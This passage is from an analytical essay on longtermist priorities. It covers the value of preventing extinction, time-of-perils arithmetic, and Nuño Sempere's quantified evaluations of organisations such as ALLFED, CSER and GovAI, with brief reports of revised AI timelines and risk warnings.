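One reader commented that suffering risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) should "loom large" in any estimate of the future's value. The reader still favoured preventing extinction, because suffering evolved once and could evolve again, and intelligent, compassionate beings would be there to guard against it. Rozendal agreed that suffering risks are important, and said he had other reasons for mentioning them only under invulnerability. But a spacefaring civilisation could spread suffering much further than evolution on one planet could, so the reader's argument requires those beings to be quite reliable at preventing it.

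Anthony DiGiovanni's *A longtermist critique*, a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, disputes both their essay's ethical premises and its predictions about future civilisations. DiGiovanni concludes that the value of preventing extinction is not robustly positive, though he doesn't conclude that extinction would be good. He thinks longtermists would do better to reduce suffering risks or improve the course of the future directly. Konstantin Pilz, Aaron Bergman and colleagues, a "red team" assigned to criticise the original essay, also explain why preventing extinction could have negative expected value.

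Part of this dispute is about ethics, so even perfect forecasts would not settle it. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can compensate for extreme suffering will reject the optimistic conclusion under almost any forecast. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes recent arguments that humanity's existence has value of its own, in addition to the welfare of future people. Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that defining existential risk as a loss of value ties the whole field to one group's values, and they propose studying the risks separately from the ethics of extinction. That would let people who disagree about ethics share estimates of, say, crop losses, but it would not help a funder decide how much more to spend on preventing extinction than on preventing collapse.

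The *Better Futures* essays, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025, move the debate away from whether the future is better than nothing. William MacAskill, their main author, argues that a future can be good and still fall far short of what was possible. If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future would be worth 10% of the best feasible one, eliminating extinction risk would add 2% of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9), 36 times as much. This calculation assumes complete success in each case, which is not achievable, so someone who knows how to stop a pandemic but not how to improve the values of the 23rd century should still work on the pandemic.

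### Lasting safety and its price

Rozendal suggests that the goal of existential risk reduction is "civilizational invulnerability", from which a good future could follow. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which Manheim's work on fragility builds on, explains why this might be hard. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing serious harm, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have very diverse motives. As an example, Bostrom imagines a world in which people could make nuclear weapons in a kitchen from common materials. Millions of people would be able to destroy a city, a few would do it, and ordinary policing could not stop them all.

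One possible route to safety is technological maturity, Bostrom's term for having nearly all the productive power and control over nature that is feasible. Few dangerous inventions would then remain undiscovered. But a civilisation has to reach maturity first, and it could do so under a bad government. Bostrom also discusses two other remedies, much stronger preventive policing, including mass surveillance, and effective global governance. Rozendal expects that any workable strategy would combine technology with cultural, legislative and economic change, in proportions nobody has worked out.

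Surveillance illustrates the trade-off Rozendal raises between safety and the quality of the future. If a global surveillance system cut total existential risk from 20% to 5%, but made the surviving future worth a fifth less because the system's owners could suppress dissent indefinitely, the expected value would fall from 0.80 to 0.76 (0.95 × 0.8). The system is worth having only if it reduces the quality of the future by less than about 16%. The danger is greater still for suffering risks, because the system could also make a cruel regime impossible to overthrow.

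Lasting safety also affects how valuable it is to reduce risk now. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* and other papers that a high level of existential risk makes reducing it now less valuable, unless the risk later falls a great deal. In the simplest version, risk is the same every century and each century survived is worth one unit. At 20% per century, if humanity survives this century, it can expect five units (1 ÷ 0.2), counting the present one. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05 units. Eliminating all 20 points is worth only one unit, because the risk returns to 20% in the next century. With a constant risk of 1%, survivors can expect 100 units, so reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 20 times as much.

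Longtermists who think that present risk is high usually avoid this result by assuming a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. If risk is 20% this century and 0.01% per century from then on, survivors can expect 10,000 units, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 100 units. But if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, most civilisations don't survive it, and the same reduction is worth only about 1.5 units.

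Thorstad told Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert, in the podcast interview *David Thorstad*, that he doubts the evidence that risk will fall by many orders of magnitude and stay that low. He still favours preventing pandemics, because saving people now alive is reason enough, but he disputes that the effect of such work on the distant future makes it the best use of money.

Space settlement is one answer to his doubt. If five settlements each had an independent 10% chance of being destroyed in a century, the chance of losing all five would be 0.001%. Spreading out in this way protects well against asteroids and pandemics, but the risks would not be independent if the settlements were at war with one another or exposed to the same hostile AI.

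A more general reply is that nobody needs to be confident that we live in a time of perils. Someone who gives the short version a 1% chance, and otherwise expects 20% risk forever, should value a reduction in risk of one percentage point at about 1.05 units, roughly twenty times its value without that chance. Christian Tarsney argues along these lines in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, but warns that the case may then depend on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. This reply doesn't refute Thorstad's arithmetic, but it does mean that his doubts about the evidence lower the value of the work without eliminating it. The same reasoning also requires longtermists to count small chances of enormously bad futures. If lasting safety preserved such a future, the 10,000 units would be negative.

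## What do such uncertainties do to evaluations of longtermist organisations and grants?

Funders have to choose between projects long before anyone settles these questions. Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), tried to quantify such choices in 2021 and 2022. His work doesn't build on Rozendal's list, but it uses several of the same unknowns as inputs.

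### The 2021 evaluations

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) reviewed twelve organisations to see how useful a "quantified evaluation" would be in this field. For each, he listed the questions someone would have to answer to estimate its impact, answered them tentatively, and stated how much he trusted his answers. The project took him between two weeks and a month of part-time work.

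Sempere got no comparable impact figures out of it. GiveWell, which evaluates mostly global health charities, can rank them by cost-effectiveness. To rank longtermist organisations this way, he would have had to quantify the remaining unknowns for each one and convert everything to a common unit. One candidate was the "microtopia", a millionth of the value of an ideal longtermist utopia. Estimating its size requires a view on how good the future could be, which is Rozendal's sixth uncertainty.

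In his entry on LessWrong, an online forum with a lot of AI safety research, Sempere could estimate the quantity of research but not its impact. He assumed that 100 votes for posts represent two weeks of a researcher's work, so the 40,000 votes of 2020 come to about 17 years of research. LessWrong had a staff of about six. To estimate impact, he would have needed to know what the research was worth and whether the researchers would have published it elsewhere anyway.

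When he lacked numbers, he often relied on other people's judgement. For the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, he cited grants of $55 million and then another $8 million from the funder Open Philanthropy. For the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, he relied on its status, which he called a lagging indicator. This is reasonable for a quick review, but a funder who reads the review is partly learning what other funders already thought.

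### Food after a catastrophe

The most detailed case is the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), Denkenberger's organisation, which plans how to feed people if, for example, a nuclear war blocks out the sun. With ALLFED's inputs, its model of its own impact gave about 95% confidence that an extra dollar for food for such disasters did more good than an extra dollar for AI safety. The figure fell to about 50% when Sempere's inputs were used.

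Denkenberger replied in the comments with a simplified version of the central calculation:

gain = P(war) × long-term loss × share of the loss averted

If a full-scale nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening in the next thirty years and would destroy 10% of humanity's long-term potential, a plan that would avert half of that loss is worth 0.5% of the whole future. The loss of potential is the 1 − *r* × *v* of the previous section, so it depends on both the chance and the quality of recovery. With the 42% mean loss from the published survey, the same plan is worth 2.1%, and with Sandberg's 7% it is worth 0.35%. A commenter on the forum post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* thought even 7% was too high.

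Sempere mainly disagreed with the last factor. In ALLFED's model, spending $30–200 million would avert 3–50% of the damage. Sempere first estimated 0–5%, for spending of $50 million to $50 billion. He had misread ALLFED's percentages as shares of humanity's entire future, when they were shares of the damage from a war. After Denkenberger explained this, Sempere raised his upper limit to 15% in the spreadsheet but didn't change the post, so the published 50% still includes the mistake.

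He remained sceptical and asked what someone with $100 million in 1980 could have done about a pandemic or financial crisis at an unknown date in the next hundred years. He doubted that they could have made COVID-19 or the 2008 crisis more than 10% better. Denkenberger answered that governments had already spent billions preparing for pandemics, whereas ALLFED could find no preparations for feeding populations through a disaster lasting several years, and that the first money spent on a problem usually does the most good. This is a good reason to expect a higher return on food planning, but it doesn't do much to answer Sempere's other worry, that officials would ignore the plan or forget it existed. Denkenberger accepted that the plan could fail in many ways and said that some of the money should go on keeping institutions up to date as their staff change.

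It is also unclear how much a donor should infer from the 95% or the 50%. Both are probabilities that food planning is better than AI safety work, and neither measures how much better. Suppose AI safety work is worth one unit per dollar, and food planning has even odds of being worth ten units or half a unit. Food planning then has a 50% chance of being better, but its expected value is more than five times as high. Sempere considered the 50% a fairly good result. He thought it made the case for working on food more robust than he had expected, even though he no longer trusted ALLFED's 95%.

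Oddly, Sandberg's version of the model gave close to 100% confidence, higher than ALLFED's own, even though Sandberg later published far lower estimates of lasting damage than the survey's. If he used similar estimates in 2021, other inputs must have more than offset them.

### Counting researchers at CSER

The harshest entry is on CSER, which had hosted Rozendal two years earlier. Sempere skimmed the past work of the researchers on its website and sorted them by whether they seemed "aligned" (roughly, working on things he considered valuable for the long-term future). He counted about 5 as aligned, 4 as uncertain and 14 as "unaligned or unproductive". Commenters on a draft called this "almost unfairly subjective", and he published their objection along with the count.

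Sempere labelled his entry on CSER an "unmitigated inside view". When a reader asked what that meant, he explained that CSER's leaders presumably thought their work was valuable and knew more about it than he did, so he should probably have averaged his impression with theirs, but hadn't. The reader pointed out that this applied to every organisation in the post. Sempere replied that the issue had stood out with CSER because the evaluation was so negative.

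The post doesn't say who is in which group, so nobody can check the count. Much of the count must depend on questions from Rozendal's list. CSER's staff included people who studied societal collapse and systemic vulnerability. Someone who thinks that society is resilient and that survivors would almost certainly rebuild will find much of that work irrelevant, while someone who doubts either will find it central. A reader who disagrees with Sempere about fragility could get very different numbers from the same web page.

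Web pages are a poor guide to an organisation. Sempere was surprised at how small the Future of Humanity Institute's biosecurity team looked, and a contractor for the team replied that it also worked with doctoral students, summer fellows and people employed jointly with other groups, and had recent recruits who weren't on the site yet. He had also complained that ALLFED didn't answer his questions about its budget. ALLFED could find no such questions, and he had probably confused its address, allfed.info, with allfed.org.

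### What Sempere and his readers concluded

Sempere estimated that an earlier review of 24 grants by the Long-Term Future Fund had two significant mistakes and about six minor ones, and that his evaluation of ten prize-winning forum posts had significant errors in at least three. He warned readers against using the new evaluations for real decisions as they stood.

Rozendal closes by observing that the field is messy and very far from allowing GiveWell's kind of comparison, but that some organisations could still be much more valuable than others for the same money. He adds that longtermists deliberately look for impact where it is hard to measure, which makes them difficult to evaluate. This last point seems right to me, and it means that a weak organisation can give the same explanation for its lack of measurable results as a strong one.

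Readers mostly welcomed the attempt. One wanted more emphasis on whether ALLFED was good for the people on its large team, a question Sempere had listed himself, because a substantial part of ALLFED's value might lie in training them for later work. Sempere had also asked whether the research of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on suffering risks, mattered only to people with suffering-focused ethics. A former fellow there thought most of it would be useful to other longtermists too, since much of the AI work could also reduce extinction risk. If so, the organisation's value depends less than its mission suggests on the dispute about whether the future is good.

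In another forum thread, *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects*, a respondent favoured grantmakers making their own quick estimates, because these clarify their intuitions and let them compare projects within one model. The respondent doubted that a public evaluator could do much more, because its estimates would have such wide ranges. Sempere's results fit this view quite well. The exchange with Denkenberger exposed a misunderstanding that neither would have noticed without the numbers, but a donor could not have used the final percentages with much confidence.

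### Six researchers and nine grants

If people can't estimate a grant's absolute value, they may still be able to judge that it is worth three times as much as another. Sempere tested this in 2022, in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*. He asked six researchers, friends or colleagues whose judgement he trusted, to compare nine grants by estimating what each had achieved relative to a world in which Open Philanthropy hadn't made it.

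They began by estimating the grants' value in two ways. In the first, they looked at pairs of grants in an app and estimated how many times more valuable one was than the other. In the second, they compared the grants in each category with a reference grant, and then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. One participant estimated that such a year reduces existential risk by 0.03%. The participants then saw both sets of results, gave a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again.

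Sempere was very surprised that in many cases a participant's two initial estimates of the same grant didn't overlap. Each estimate was a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. If both intervals were that reliable, both would contain the true value, and therefore overlap, at least 80% of the time. The participants were probably far too confident, though Sempere notes that some may have been estimating averages, for which narrower ranges make sense.

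After the discussion, the group largely agreed. The most highly rated grant went to Oxford researchers studying the global politics of AI (the group now called GovAI). On a scale where all the grants together total roughly 100, one participant's range for this grant was 0.1 to 1,000 and another's was −16 to 54. The other four ranges had lower bounds between 20 and 48 and upper bounds between 90 and 233. Sempere points out that all six ranges overlap, but they do so only between 48 and 54. The widest range would overlap with almost any other, and the one that extends below zero includes the possibility that the grant did harm.

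Sempere calls the convergence a weak but positive sign of accuracy. It is weak because the participants moved in similar circles and had all read his briefing, which contained some of his own opinions. People can learn from each other in an hour of conversation, but they can also adopt the view of whoever argues best. One participant only read the notes of the discussion and still gave answers close to the others'. Sempere suggests having a second group make estimates independently, which would be a much better test. Until someone does that, the non-overlapping answers from single individuals are more informative than the convergence, because group pressure can't explain them.

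The method at least takes little work. The experiment took 20 to 40 hours, and Sempere calculated that 0.5 to 2 full-time workers could evaluate all the grants that effective altruists make in a year, which he guessed at 300 to 1,000.

### The GovAI calculation

For important decisions, Sempere preferred to model the steps by which a grant is supposed to have an effect. He gave GovAI as a quick example, with these inputs:

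- a 12% chance of AGI before 2030
- a 30% chance that, if so, someone builds it in Britain
- a 90% chance that, if so, the builder is the AI company DeepMind
- an increase from 50% to 55% in the chance that it goes well, thanks to GovAI

He reports a 0.081% reduction in existential risk, but the correct product is 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05, or 0.162%, twice as much. Also multiplying by the initial 50% gives the published figure, but that would be a mistake, since the five percentage points are already the whole improvement.

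Sempere then replaced the single numbers with ranges and reported 0.52%. But the ranges he printed average only about 0.05%, and a few lines later he uses 0.72%, so the estimates for one organisation differ more than tenfold within a short passage. He wrote that nobody should be surprised if such figures vary by a factor of ten. That is fair when the inputs are uncertain, but part of the variation here comes from arithmetic.

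None of these errors changes his conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity. He used another researcher's estimate that a 0.01% reduction in existential risk is worth $100 million to $1 billion. At the lower value, the grant of $429,770 would pay for itself if it raised the chance of AGI going well by little more than a thousandth of a percentage point. At such values, almost any AI grant that helps at all passes, and a donor can't use the calculation to choose between two AI grants. It also leaves out the chance that GovAI does harm. Its advantage, which Sempere stresses, is that each step is visible, so a critic can identify which number is wrong.

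### Doubts about AI risk, and a new date

In a 2023 essay, Sempere gave three main reasons for distrusting very high estimates of existential risk from AI, such as 80% by 2070.

People who worry about AI have spent years looking for arguments that it is dangerous and passing on the best ones, while far fewer people have had the time or money to look for good counterarguments. If a newcomer hears ten strong arguments that AI is dangerous and two that it isn't, the imbalance is some evidence about AI, but it also reflects selection, because more people were searching on one side.

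He also doubted the community's habits of thought. If people who find the case convincing are more likely to join, stay and gain status, agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. Finally, the arguments are long chains of reasoning that use imprecise concepts, such as "intelligence" and "goals", and small mismatches between these concepts and reality can add up. If six independent steps each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is only 53%.

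Sempere still thought that existential risk from AI was important. His objection was to treating catastrophe as nearly certain.

Selection works in the other direction too, since AI companies have a large financial interest in the belief that their products are safe. There may also be several routes to catastrophe, so the case for it need not depend on one chain of reasoning. Two independent arguments that each have a 50% chance of being right give a 75% chance that at least one is. And an unreliable chain of reasoning leaves us uncertain, which is no more reason to be confident of a good outcome than of a bad one. These replies weaken Sempere's case against moderately high estimates, but they do little to defend near certainty, which is what he was arguing against.

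Enthusiasts have since been more accurate than doubters about the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic, which put them closer to the truth than the superforecasters, even though the leaders had an obvious interest in the answer and the superforecasters were disinterested and had excellent records.

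Sentinel, a forecasting group that Sempere helped to found, has also changed its mind. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that it moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. This is the group's forecast, and it doesn't mean that Sempere has withdrawn the 2023 essay, which was about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks that superhuman AI has a 10% chance of ending in disaster can expect it three years sooner and still say 10%. They may want to raise the figure because there is less time to prepare, but that requires a further argument.

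Others have made claims about the danger itself. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano, whose working year was a unit of value in the grant experiment, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By November he was talking about a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and calling for a pause, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). "Meaningful" could mean anything from a few percent upwards, so Christiano could see a meaningful risk and still agree with Sempere that doom is far from certain.

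A change in when AI is expected to arrive can by itself change which grants look best. If the chance of AGI before 2030 is 60% instead of 12%, GovAI's figure rises from 0.162% to 0.81%, even with no new evidence about whether GovAI helps. Earlier AI also weakens the case for food planning. At a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, moving the date of superhuman AI from mid-2031 to mid-2028 lowers the chance that a war comes first from about 4.5% to about 1.5%. If AI then settles humanity's fate, for better or worse, ALLFED loses most of its case for funding.
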